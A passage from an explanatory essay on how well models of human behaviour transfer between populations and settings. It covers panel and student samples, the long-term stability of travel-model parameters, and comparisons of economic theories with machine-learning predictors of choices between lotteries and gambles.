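There is good evidence that panel members do differ, at least in how they value their time. When the Dutch government updated its official figures for the value of travel time, researchers interviewed more than 5,000 members of an online panel in November 2009. In *Use of internet panels versus en-route recruitment in value-of-time estimation*, Kouwenhoven, de Jong and colleagues compared them with people recruited during a journey and found that the panel members valued their time substantially less.

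In the invented example, an hour was worth $6 to students and $12 to other commuters. A Dutch planner who relied on the panel would therefore be in much the same position as the planner who relied on the campus data, even though the panel was meant to represent the whole country.

The likely explanation is that people who join panels have time to spare. They answer many surveys, and a good number may do it for the payment, which is small per minute. People who value their time highly are unlikely to join. A survey that records age, income and car ownership can miss this difference.

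The gap appeared again in an experiment with people recruited from an internet panel, from a separate email register, and on board vehicles or at stations. Within all three groups, people who answered while travelling valued their time more highly than those who did not. Perhaps the benefit of a shorter journey is more vivid to people who are travelling. If so, the same person could give different values of time on the same day, depending on whether they were travelling when asked.

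Changes in who agrees to take part in a survey can also hide real changes in behaviour. As incomes rise, people should become willing to pay more to save an hour, but this increase has been hard to detect in repeated surveys. Response rates fell considerably in the later surveys, partly because more busy people refused to take part. If the people who value their time most drop out, the measured value of time can stay flat while the true value rises.

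### Twenty years later

A new railway or motorway lasts for decades, so planners often need forecasts 20 or more years ahead. These forecasts assume that the model's parameters will stay the same. Fox (2015), in *Temporal transferability of mode-destination choice models*, reviewed the evidence for this assumption and found very little covering such long periods. Most of the evidence concerned how people choose between car, bus and train on the way to work.

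Some older evidence was discouraging. Ashford and Holloway compared models of household trips in Pittsburgh fitted to data from 1958 and 1967. They found that the parameters had changed substantially in those nine years, and concluded that long-term projections were likely to be unreliable except as rough orders of magnitude.

Fox ran new tests with data from Toronto and Sydney, over periods of up to 20 years. The models predicted both where people would travel and how they would get there. For Toronto, Fox and colleagues had large samples of journeys between home and work from 1986, 1996, 2001 and 2006. The basic method was to fit a model with the same variables in each year and compare the models' parameters, predictions and elasticities, which are the percentage changes in travel that follow from a 1% change in a price or a journey time.

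Fox also used a transfer index, a common measure in this field:

transfer index = (fit of old model − fit of baseline) / (fit of new model − fit of baseline)

All three fits are measured on the later year's data. "Fit" here means the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the choices people really made. The new model is the one fitted to the later year. The baseline leaves out travel times, costs and personal characteristics and reproduces only the average shares. An index of 1 means that the old model fits as well as the new one, 0 means that it fits no better than the baseline, and a negative index means that the planner would have done better using the average shares.

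Fox, Daly and colleagues (2014) found in *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice* that the Toronto models generally transferred worse the longer the gap between the year they were fitted to and the year they were used to predict. The models correctly predicted that commuters would move from local public transport to driving between 1986 and 1996, but they overestimated how many would switch and underestimated how much longer commutes would become. Fox also found that models of commuting transferred better than models of other travel. Most of the evidence is about commuting, so it may give too favourable an impression of travel models as a whole.

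### Which parameters carry over

In Fox's tests, the parameters for travel time and for personal characteristics carried over better than the parameters for cost and the constants.

The constants' poor transfer is the easiest to explain, because they include the average effect of the omitted variables, and there is no reason for that effect to be the same in another city or decade. The constant borrowed for walking to BART is an extreme case. Cost parameters probably transfer less well than time parameters because a dollar means less to people as they grow richer, while an hour is the same length for everybody in every year. Fox had to consider how to adjust cost parameters for rising incomes.

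A planner with an old or borrowed model can therefore trust its predictions about a faster bus more than its predictions about a cheaper one. Predictions about a kind of transport that the training population never had are even less reliable, because they depend partly on a constant that somebody had to guess.

Adding the right variables helps models transfer. Fox's models transferred better when he included more personal characteristics. Talvitie and Kirshner found it better to enter walking time and waiting time separately than to add them together. The invented model that left out children exaggerated how much people disliked long bus rides, and McFadden's chapter describes the opposite error. If large families tend to live far from the nearest bus stop, and their workers often take the bus because someone else needs the car, a model without family size will understate how much people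 dislike the walk. It would then give the wrong answer about where to put the stops in a city where large families live elsewhere.

The choice of variables can change a parameter a lot, even when the people stay the same. McFadden fitted a simple model to his 771 commuters, with only cost, time on board, time spent walking or waiting, and constants. It implied that they valued an hour on board at 49% of their hourly wage. In the full model, fitted to the same people, the figure was 91% for public transport and 227% for cars. A "value of time" taken from another study therefore depends on the rest of that study's model, which is one reason why Rossi and Outwater advised planners to transfer whole models and never only some of their parameters.

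More elaborate models do not always transfer better, however. Fox also tried models in which the weights of cost and travel time varied randomly from person to person, which is surely more realistic than giving everyone the same weights. These models fitted the original data better, but Fox found no evidence that they transferred better to later years, possibly because of overfitting.

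## How different are students from everyone else?

Like the planner in the invented example, psychologists and experimental economists often study students and draw conclusions about everybody. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argued that this habit has left the behavioural sciences relying on unusual people. Most subjects come from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Two-thirds of the American samples in the main journal of social psychology consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

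A narrow sample does little harm if people elsewhere behave the same way, so most of the paper compares populations. One comparison uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers adjusted the lines until people in each of 16 societies judged them equal. American undergraduates judged them equal only when one was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no sign of the illusion.

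Another comparison uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In industrialised countries, where most of the players have been students, proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders often reject offers below 30%. But when researchers ran the game in 23 small-scale societies, proposers in some of the smallest made low offers, and responders accepted them.

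By then the student results had shaped a theory. Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game in 2000, and it matched the students only when they added information about players' reputations. Henrich and colleagues point out that if all the data had come from the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, the theorists would have seen no need for that variable. The choice of training population affected which variables went into the model as well as the size of its parameters.

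Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, agreed that psychologists should study more varied people, but doubted that the games had revealed deep psychological differences. Players receive money they did not earn and must share it with an anonymous partner, so they have to guess whose money it is. The Lamalera, who hunt in groups, make very generous offers, perhaps because they regard the money as jointly owned. The Tsimane grow their food alone and may think the money belongs to whoever received it. The two peoples could have the same sense of fairness but interpret the situation differently.

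If so, the players' beliefs about who owns the money are an omitted variable, and the parameters may not differ at all. Baumard and Sperber suggest testing this by telling everyone where the money came from and how the players are related. The answer matters a great deal to a psychologist but less to someone who has used student results to predict what the Tsimane will do, because the prediction fails either way.

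### Students and other people in the same country

A planner needs to know how students differ from their neighbours, who are much more like them than the Tsimane are. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2001 review by Peterson that covered more than 7,000 studies and 650,000 people. For about half of the phenomena in the review, the effect in students differed in direction or size from the effect in other adults, and Peterson found no clear pattern that explained the differences. A researcher with a new result from students would therefore have had little basis for guessing whether it applied to anyone else.

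Snowberg and Yariv (2018) made a more controlled comparison in *Testing the Waters*. They paid 819 of the 899 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to complete an online survey. They gave the same survey to 1,001 Americans who matched the country's population in age, income and gender, and to 995 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Most of the questions had real payoffs, such as how much to invest in a risky project and how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger (the Dictator Game).

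| Average | Caltech students | Online workers | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens put into a risky project, out of 200 | 143 | 98 | 95 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| Chose the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Trick questions answered correctly, out of 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Value placed on a dollar that arrives a month later | $0.77 | $0.67 | $0.67 |

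These gaps are large enough to change a forecast. Snowberg and Yariv imagine a worker on $6,000 a month who can give up $4,000 of one month's pay to train for a better job. A worker as patient as the average student would accept if the new job paid more than $7,200 a month, while one with the patience of the other two groups would want about $8,000.

Part of the gap in giving may come from how the researchers ran the survey. The students had taken earlier versions of it, and in the first version in 2013 they gave about as much as the online workers did. Each token was also worth three times as much to the students as to everyone else, so they gave up more money with each one.

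### Why relationships can carry over when averages do not

Snowberg and Yariv then looked at whether the same traits went together in each sample, for instance whether people who took more risks also gave less. Their 11 measures make 55 pairs. Only four pairs, or 7%, had a significant positive correlation in one sample and a significant negative one in another. Another 23 pairs had the same result in all three samples. The other 28 had a significant correlation in some samples but not in the rest.

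It may seem odd that averages could differ so much while correlations mostly did not. Suppose that what people give depends on their taste for risk in this way:

giving = constant + b × taste for risk + remainder

If two populations differ only in the average effect of what the equation omits, such as age or upbringing, they have different constants but the same b. Adding 25 tokens to everyone's gift raises the average by 25 but doesn't change the correlation with risk. Similarly, the constants in Fox's travel models carried over less well than the parameters for travel time.

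This fails if the omitted variable changes b itself, or if it is correlated with a taste for risk in one population but not in the other, as having children was correlated with long bus rides in the invented city.

Many of the milder disagreements probably come from careless or inconsistent answers. Snowberg and Yariv estimated this noise by asking similar questions twice. It made up 59% of the variation in risky investments in the representative sample and 43% at Caltech. For giving, the figures were 37% and 15%. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a true correlation of 0.10 between investing and giving would appear, on average, as 0.07 at Caltech and 0.05 in the representative sample. By the study's standard, 0.07 would be significant and 0.05 would fall just short. This helps explain why, in the 28 pairs with partial agreement, the representative sample lacked a significant correlation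 20 times and the Caltech sample only nine.

The comparison is lenient, however. Two correlations agree if they have the same sign, even if one is several times larger, and a pair also counts as agreeing if none of the samples shows a significant correlation. The invented student model would pass, because higher fares put off both students and city commuters, but it would overstate the effect of a fare change on the city. The four reversals also deserve more attention than "only 7%" suggests. If every correlation were the same in all three populations, chance would produce fewer than one reversal in 55 pairs, so a few of these are probably real.

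The survey also measures a response to price, which is what a planner usually cares about. In two other versions of the giving game, the stranger received half or double what the participant gave up. Caltech students gave 9 tokens when the researchers halved the gift, 14 in the ordinary game and 26 when the researchers doubled it. The representative sample gave 39 tokens in all three. A model fitted to the students would predict that people give much more when giving is cheaper, but the representative sample did not. Snowberg and Yariv nonetheless describe the pattern across versions as similar in all their samples. The representative sample's answers were the noisiest, so some of its participants may not have read the instructions closely.

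In the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), Snowberg explains when such differences matter. Students value the future less than the present, but by a smaller margin than other people do. This matters if a policy depends on the exact size of that margin, but not if it relies only on the fact that people value the future less. Passenger forecasts mostly depend on exact sizes.

### What a survey of an elite university can show

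Although Caltech students are unusual even among students, Snowberg and Yariv say that standard experiments give similar results at Caltech and at other universities. For the version they published in 2021, they also surveyed a couple of hundred students at the University of British Columbia. Like the Caltech students, these students came closer than the general public to the economist's ideal of a rational decision-maker.

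Because their survey covered almost everyone at one university, Snowberg and Yariv could check whether students who sign up for laboratory experiments differ from those who don't. The volunteers were a little more cautious and less generous. Giving more weight to students who volunteered often lowered the average investment in the risky project from 143 tokens to 132. That drop of 11 tokens is small compared with the gap of 48 between all the students and the representative sample.

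Because the students were at one extreme on most measures, Snowberg and Yariv suggest using their results as a bound on everyone else's. If students give 14 tokens, the public probably gives at least that much. This is useful for showing that generosity exists. But we can't tell from a survey of students whether other people would score higher or lower, or by how much, so somebody has to survey the others first.

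A sample made up only of students also cannot show the effect of anything they have in common. Snowberg and Yariv reweighted the Caltech sample to match the representative one in gender and race, and the differences remained. They could not have done the same for age, because the Caltech sample had no older people, just as the planner's sample had no parents.

### Zurich residents and German farmers

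Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, compared volunteers with other students on a larger scale. Every student at the University of Zurich decides each semester whether to donate a few francs to two funds for needy and foreign students. The researchers matched these donations with records of who later took part in experiments. Among 16,666 students, 75% of the future volunteers donated when they first registered, as did 75% of the rest. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small link between donating and volunteering.

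They then ran the same experiment on students and on residents of the city, recruiting both groups in the same way and offering the same money. Each player started with 20 francs. The first player could send any part of this to the second, the experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Students and residents did not differ significantly in how much they sent, but the students returned significantly less. A model fitted to the students would therefore have worked for how much residents sent, but would have underestimated how much they returned.

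Whether such games predict behaviour outside the laboratory is a separate question, which Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) call largely unresolved in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*. The Zurich donations offer some evidence that they do, since students who donated more also gave more in a version of the Dictator Game, but the correlation was only 0.29.

In *How (un)informative are experiments with students for other social groups?*, Grüner, Lehberger and colleagues compared 150 German agriculture students with 150 German farmers. They criticised the Caltech survey for paying students almost three times as much as other people, and offered both of their own groups the same stakes, at three levels, though the farmers received a larger fee for turning up.

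Farmers and students had almost identical attitudes to risk. Out of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, both groups picked the safer one 5.90 times on average when the stakes were medium, and their averages differed by less than 0.2 at the other levels. The farmers were less patient. When the stakes were lowest, they chose the earlier of two lotteries in 11.5 out of 20 decisions, compared with 7.6 for the students. They were also more willing to reject a low offer in the Ultimatum Game, demanding 37% to 39% of the money, compared with about 33% for the students.

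Farmers and students had similar attitudes to risk but differed in patience, so similarity on the first trait did not predict similarity on the second. The result on risk is itself uncertain, because an earlier German study found agricultural students more risk-averse than farmers. The findings on generosity were mixed, which casts doubt on using students as a lower bound for how generous other people are. Higher stakes also seemed to make farmers, but not students, more trusting and more willing to reward generous treatment, so a relationship found in one group may not hold in the other.

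Sex may explain some of these differences, because 84% of the farmers were men and 74% of the students were women. Most farmers in Germany are men, but agricultural students there are split roughly evenly between men and women, so the study probably compared farmers with an unusual group of students.

### Drivers and students in a simulator

A study of road tolls comes closer to the planner's problem. Part of what a toll buys is a predictable journey, so whether drivers pay it depends partly on their attitude to risk. The Federal Highway Administration (2013), the American government's roads agency, funded experiments with more than 550 drivers in Atlanta and Orlando. The researchers also tested 210 students, because the agency wanted to know whether students, who are cheaper to recruit, could substitute for drivers.

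Some tasks were plain lotteries and others used a driving simulator. *Eliciting Risk Attitudes from Route Choices over Simulated Driving Choices* (Dixit, Harb and colleagues, 2013) describes the simulator task. The participant drives for two to four minutes from home to work and earns a wage of $4, $5 or $6 for arriving. They choose between a toll road that is always clear and a free road with a stated 30%, 50% or 70% chance that a school bus will hold up the traffic, in which case the wage drops to 25 cents.

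With a wage of $5 and a 50% chance of a bus, the free road pays $2.63 on average. If the toll is $1.90, the toll road pays a certain $3.10, and anyone who doesn't enjoy gambling should take it. If the toll is $3.70, it pays only $1.30, and a driver who still takes it must dislike risk a lot. By varying the toll and the chance of a bus, the researchers could estimate how strongly people disliked risk.

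At first, students took more risks than drivers in the simulator, and drivers were more pessimistic than students in the lotteries. The Federal Highway Administration reports that these differences disappeared "with very minimal experience", and concludes that students and simple lotteries may be sufficient for studies of this kind. *Measuring Risk Aversion to Guide Transportation Policy* (Dixit, Harb and colleagues, 2015) also found that the groups converged after a little repetition.

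Even the conclusion about risk calls for caution, because the agency based it on a preliminary analysis and did not report how large a difference the experiments could have missed. Dixit and colleagues (2013) studied 272 of the drivers and found no difference between Atlanta and Orlando after allowing for demographics, but they found that attitudes to risk varied with age. The drivers were aged 18 to 75. Even if students match the drivers' average, they may be a poor guide to attitudes in a town with many retired people.

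Even if students and drivers have the same attitude to risk, that is not enough to predict which road they will take, because the simulator removes most of the reasons people choose differently. Everyone in it makes the same trip in the same car, and the researchers decide what a delay will cost. The payment does not depend on how long the drive takes, so the task cannot measure how much people value their time.

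Outside the simulator, the cost of being late varies from person to person. Suppose a student and a nurse each choose between a $2 toll road and a free road with a 30% chance of a long delay. Being late would cost the student the equivalent of $3, for missing part of a lecture, and the nurse $15 in lost pay. If both care only about expected cost, the student takes the free road, which has an expected cost of $0.90 for the student, and the nurse pays the toll, because the free road's expected cost for the nurse is $4.50. A planner who knew only that they had the same attitude to risk would have expected them to take the same road.

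The study also required drivers to have a licence and an insured vehicle, so its results cannot show how people choose between a car and a bus. In the invented city, the student model would have failed even if students and other commuters had been equally willing to take risks. A planner could reasonably take a figure for attitudes to risk from students, as long as the rest of the model is based on people who commute in the city.

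## Do simple theories or flexible predictors carry over better?

Most of the models in the earlier sections are short equations whose form a modeller chose in advance. A modeller can instead use a *black-box predictor*, a flexible machine-learning method with no theory of behaviour built in. Both approaches search a set of possible rules for the one that fits the data best, as Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Economists search a small set of interpretable rules, while machine-learning methods search a very large set. The large set is more likely to contain a rule that fits a given group closely, but that rule may not predict another group as well.

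*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough comparison of simple theories and flexible predictors, tests how well each predicts what people say a lottery is worth to them. A lottery might be a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Experimenters ask each participant what guaranteed amount would be equally good, and economists call the answer the *certainty equivalent*.

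### Two theories of what a lottery is worth

*Expected utility* is the older theory. It converts each prize into a subjective value, averages the values using the probabilities, and converts the result back into dollars. For a lottery that pays x dollars with probability p and otherwise y dollars, a common version is

certainty equivalent = (p × x^α + (1 − p) × y^α)^(1/α)

If α is 1, the lottery is worth its average payoff. If α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the person dislikes risk. With α = 0.8, a 10% chance of $100 is worth about $6, less than its average payoff of $10, and a 90% chance of $100 is worth about $88, less than its average payoff of $90.

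Real people often pay more than the average payoff for a long shot, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and yet dislike risk when they will probably win. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which grew out of the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, allows for this by replacing the probability p with a weight:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When δ and γ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, a 10% chance gets a weight of 21% and a 90% chance gets a weight of 79%. If α is still 0.8, the long shot is now worth about $14 and the likely win about $74. The theory also has a separate exponent for losses, which gives it four parameters, compared with one for the version of expected utility in the study.

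Andrews and colleagues compared these theories with two black-box predictors, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a lottery mainly from the answers to similar lotteries.

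### Within a pool and across pools

The data came from 14 experimental papers and covered 44 groups of participants, or subject pools. Thirty of the pools came from one study by l'Haridon and Vieider, who ran the same experiment in 30 countries. The pools ranged in size from 72 to 8,906 answers.

Andrews and colleagues first tested each method within a pool, fitting it to nine-tenths of the answers and predicting the rest. Both black-box predictors beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, though not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

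They then fitted each method to one pool and predicted another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. Let e(A → B) be the typical error, in dollars, of a method fitted to pool A when it predicts the answers in pool B. The study uses three measures:

transfer error = e(A → B)

normalised transfer error = e(A → B) / (lowest e(B → B) of any method)

transfer deterioration = e(A → B) / e(B → B) of the same method

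Suppose a method fitted to people in Illinois is off by $6 in California. Refitted to the Californian answers it would be off by $5, and the best of the other methods, also fitted to those answers, would be off by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalised transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Normalising helps because some pools are harder to predict than others, whatever the method. Transfer deterioration indicates how much a modeller would gain by collecting data from the new pool. (The 2025 version of the paper calls the normalised error "transfer shortfall".)

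The ranges in this table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all the pairs.

| | Error within a pool, relative to the random forest | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
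| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

All four methods did nearly as well as a method fitted to the new pool in the easiest transfers, but the black-box predictors did far worse than the theories in the hardest ones. Expected utility was the least accurate method when fitted and tested on the same pool, but it had the lowest normalised error at the 95th percentile.

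The random forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two had similar errors. Its advantage was rarely large, but where it did worse, its error was sometimes several times that of prospect theory, and almost 33 times in the worst case. Prospect theory is therefore only slightly preferable for a modeller who cares about the typical transfer, but strongly preferable for one who has to avoid very large errors.

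Testing the forest on more data from the same pool would not have shown that it transfers poorly to other pools. Andrews and colleagues found that tuning the black-box predictors to do well within the training pool made them transfer worse than leaving their settings at the defaults. Fitting the predictors to three pools at once narrowed but did not close the gap between them and the theories.

### What the ranges promise about a new pool

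The ranges also serve as forecasts for a new, 45th pool. They contain 90% of the observed pairs, but the guaranteed coverage for a new pool is lower because its errors have not been observed. With 45 pools there would be 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs, and the existing 44 pools supply 1,892 of them, or 43/45. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 0.90 × 43/45 = 86%. An earlier version of the paper (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) guaranteed only 81% for the same ranges because its proof was weaker. The latest version is in *Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026), a dissertation by one of the co-authors. It keeps the 86% and the main findings, and describes the evidence against relying on the black-box predictors' advantage within a pool as "suggestive".

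The guarantee assumes that the new pool comes from the same source as the old ones, so nobody could have singled it out in advance as unusual. Taking a model from a campus to a city breaks this assumption, because the planner already knows that the city is different. Andrews and colleagues say McFadden's BART forecast probably breaks it too, since Bay Area commuters before and after a new railway are not two random draws from one collection.

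To see how much depends on this assumption, they let the new pool resemble some of the 44 more than others. Even when they chose these resemblances to favour the random forest as much as possible, its normalised error at the 95th percentile was no lower than prospect theory's. This is reassuring if the new pool is an unusual mix of familiar ones, but the test doesn't cover a kind of pool that is missing from all 44.

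### New people or new lotteries?

Overfitting is the obvious explanation for the random forest's failures. A forest can fit quirks of one pool of people, such as a liking for prizes that contain a lucky number, and then predict the same quirks in people who don't have them. Prospect theory has no parameter for lucky numbers, so it could not make this error.

Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country data. Participants in 29 of the countries had valued the same 28 lotteries, and those in the other had valued 24 of them. A method fitted in one country and tested in another was therefore tested on new people but almost no new lotteries. The forest should still have done badly if its problem was that it learned quirks of particular groups, but all the methods had practically the same transfer errors. Their normalised errors were also close together, at no more than about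 1.25 even near the top of the range.

The researchers then kept the people the same and changed the lotteries. They pooled the answers from all the countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate domain, so a method fitted to one lottery had to predict the answers to another. The theories beat the black-box predictors by an even wider margin than in the original test. Fitting a forest to a single lottery is an extreme test, because the forest cannot learn from it how answers depend on the prizes. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers fitted the methods to three or five lotteries.

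An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose the training data contain only one lottery, a 50% chance of winning $10 and otherwise nothing, and people value it at $3. Expected utility fits this with an α of about 0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another pool value the same lottery at $4, both predictions are $1 too low. Now suppose a new lottery pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts $10.87, while the tree still predicts $3 even though the lottery pays at least $10.

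The original 44 pools show the same thing. In three of them, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When Andrews and colleagues fitted the methods to one of these three pools, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training pools. They could also predict much of the variation in this ratio from features of the lotteries in the training and test pools, such as the average prize. These predictions had about 70% less squared error than a constant guess, and they used no information about how people in either pool had answered.

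So the flexible methods had more trouble with new situations than with new people. The three pools with fixed prizes also share a problem with the student survey, because the effect of a variable can't be estimated from data in which it never varies. The theories avoided this problem because their formulas already specify how prizes affect value, so an answer about a $10 prize constrains the answer about a $20 prize. This works only for variables that the theory includes, so it would not have helped the planner with the effect of children.

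### How far this applies to commuters

A random forest may predict new commuters' choices as well as a logit model does when the training data already cover the journeys they are choosing among. For a longer journey or a higher fare than any in the data, the forest will predict roughly what it predicts for the most extreme journey it was fitted to, while the logit model will extend the trend.

Extending a trend helps only if the trend continues. For travellers who mind the first half hour on a bus more than the time after it, the straight-line model gave an 18% chance of taking an hour's ride when the true chance was 50%. A forest that treated the hour as half an hour would have given 57%. The theories of risk carried over well because they were roughly right about how a lottery's value changes with its prizes and probabilities, but other theories may be wrong about the trends they extend.

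New people may matter more than these results suggest. L'Haridon and Vieider recruited university students in every country, so even their most distant pools were all young and educated. Their data can't be used to test how well any of the methods would carry over from students to the public.

The measures also understate errors in forecasting a pool's average answer, which matter most to a planner. They are based on predictions of individual answers, and individuals in the same pool disagree a lot about the same lottery. Suppose this disagreement alone gives an error of $5, and people in a new pool value every lottery $3 less on average. The error for individuals rises only to √(5² + 3²) = $5.83, giving a normalised error of 1.17, but a forecast of the average is wrong by the full $3. With a normalised error of 1.25, the forecast would be wrong by $3.75. The near-tie in the 30-country test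 therefore means that the methods coped about equally well with new people, but they may all have got the averages wrong.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2019 study, by Gechter and co-authors, of programmes that give poor families money on certain conditions. It also found that models based on economic theory gave better policy recommendations for new places than black-box predictors.

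### Collecting thousands of gambles

If flexible methods fail in situations they were not trained on, an obvious remedy is to train them on many more situations. Researchers have done this for choices between gambles, starting from two public contests.

Erev, Plonsky and colleagues ran choice prediction competitions in 2015 and 2018. Most participants in the experiments were undergraduates. Each problem offered two gambles, and participants chose between them 25 times. For the first five choices they saw only the payoff from the gamble they chose, and after that they also saw the other gamble's payoff. In some problems the probabilities were hidden. Competitors received part of the data and had to predict what proportion of people would choose each gamble in problems the competitors had not seen.

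*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide range of standard machine-learning methods made very poor predictions for the 2015 competition when they received only the description of the gambles. The organisers' own psychological model, BEAST, beat them all, and so did the winner, a small modification of BEAST with no machine learning. But no version of prospect theory, which is also a psychological theory, reached the top ten.

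BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, does not bend the probabilities as prospect theory does. According to the model, a person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, and e is random error. ST stands for the results of a few imagined draws from each gamble. These draws reflect four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring mainly about whether one wins or loses, and avoiding immediate regret.

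Bourgin and colleagues thought machine learning had failed mostly for lack of data. The 2018 competition, the larger of the two, had only 210 problems, so they collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. This dataset is now known as *choices13k*.

They also used a theory as the starting point for a flexible method, which they called a *cognitive model prior*. They generated about 100,000 artificial problems like those of the 2015 competition, used BEAST to predict what people would choose in each, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then continued the training on the much smaller set of real human choices, changing the network only slightly at each step. The network began with the theory's account of how choices depend on prizes and probabilities, and training on human choices corrected that account where it was wrong. They did the same with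 about 85,000 problems for the 2018 competition.

This greatly improved on the best previous results for both competitions. It also helped on choices13k, although the theory was less necessary there because a network could have learned from thousands of real problems without it.

The method does not require a correct theory. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the method to the prices of financial options. A neural network trained first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real prices substantially outperformed both the economic model and a network trained on real prices alone, even though the economic model may have been misspecified.

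### What the networks learned about online participants

The 13,000 problems in choices13k covered far more situations than any earlier dataset, but the answers came from online participants. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues used neural networks trained on these data to develop what they presented as a more accurate theory of how people choose. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, asked whether such networks had learned about people in general or about this dataset.

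They compared models and datasets and found signs of the second. The clearest sign came from problems in which one gamble is plainly better than the other. Suppose gamble A pays $20 or $10 with equal chances, and gamble B pays $15 or $10 with the same chances. Nobody who understands the question has a reason to choose B. Yet the choices in choices13k on problems like this were consistently closer to an even split than they should have been. Thomas and colleagues suspected *decision noise*, meaning choices that don't reflect a person's preferences, for example because the person wasn't paying attention.

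Suppose 95% of attentive people choose A, but a fifth of all the answers are no better than coin tosses. The observed share is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

A network that fits the data well will predict 86%, which is wrong by nine points for attentive people. It will also underestimate how strongly they respond to changes. If a better prize moves attentive people from 40% to 60%, the noisy data will move only from 42% to 58%.

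To test their suspicion, Thomas and colleagues took a neural network trained on data from a laboratory study and added a model of decision noise. The combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model not trained on that dataset. Much of the difference between the datasets therefore seems to come from how noisily people answered rather than what they wanted. Noise may not be the full explanation, since models trained on choices13k still predicted it better.

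Across the 30 countries, a change of people did not put the flexible methods at a particular disadvantage. But in this case, a change in who answered and how carefully they answered was enough to make a neural network's predictions misleading, even though it had learned from thousands of different problems. Noisy answers distort the parameters of simple theories too, but a modeller can add a noise term to a theory and re-estimate it for each new group. In a neural network, noise and preferences are mixed together unless someone separates them, as Thomas and colleagues did.

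### Combining theory and machine learning

A hybrid called BEAST-GB won the 2018 competition. Plonsky and colleagues, who built it, describe it in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025). "GB" stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. The trees' inputs are the raw description of the gambles, BEAST's prediction, and other quantities based on psychological theory.

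Bourgin and colleagues describe earlier work by Plonsky's team that shows how a theory, BEAST, can help machine-learning methods predict choices. Given only the raw gambles, these methods predicted much less accurately than BEAST. When the team added the ingredients of BEAST as extra inputs, a random forest did better than BEAST itself, and adding BEAST's final predictions improved it further. A tree that can split on whether BEAST favours gamble A no longer has to learn from a few hundred examples how prizes and probabilities combine.

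A cognitive model prior builds the theory into the network before it is trained on human data, while BEAST-GB takes the theory as inputs alongside each problem. The second approach needs more expert work because someone has to break the theory down into useful inputs, and there may be several ways to do that.

Plonsky and colleagues later tested the hybrid on other data. On choices13k, it predicted more accurately than neural networks that were trained on large amounts of data but did not use the theory. It also did well in experiments where BEAST alone predicted poorly, so the machine learning was making up for faults in the theory.

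The most relevant test for someone borrowing a model used experimental settings not used in training. In those settings, BEAST-GB predicted choices better than assuming that people would choose as others had in earlier experiments. Observed choices partly reflect quirks of the experiment that produced them, and a model fitted to many problems can average some of these out. All of these tests involved choices between gambles, where the experimenter decides which facts matter and shows them to the participant. A planner building a similar hybrid for commuters first has to decide which facts about them to collect.

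## How can a modeller decide which variables to include?

Most modellers judge a variable by whether adding it improves the model's predictions. They may also try to keep the list short, to include the causes of the behaviour, or to include whatever the decision at hand depends on. Each approach can leave out a variable that another would include.

### Predictive gain

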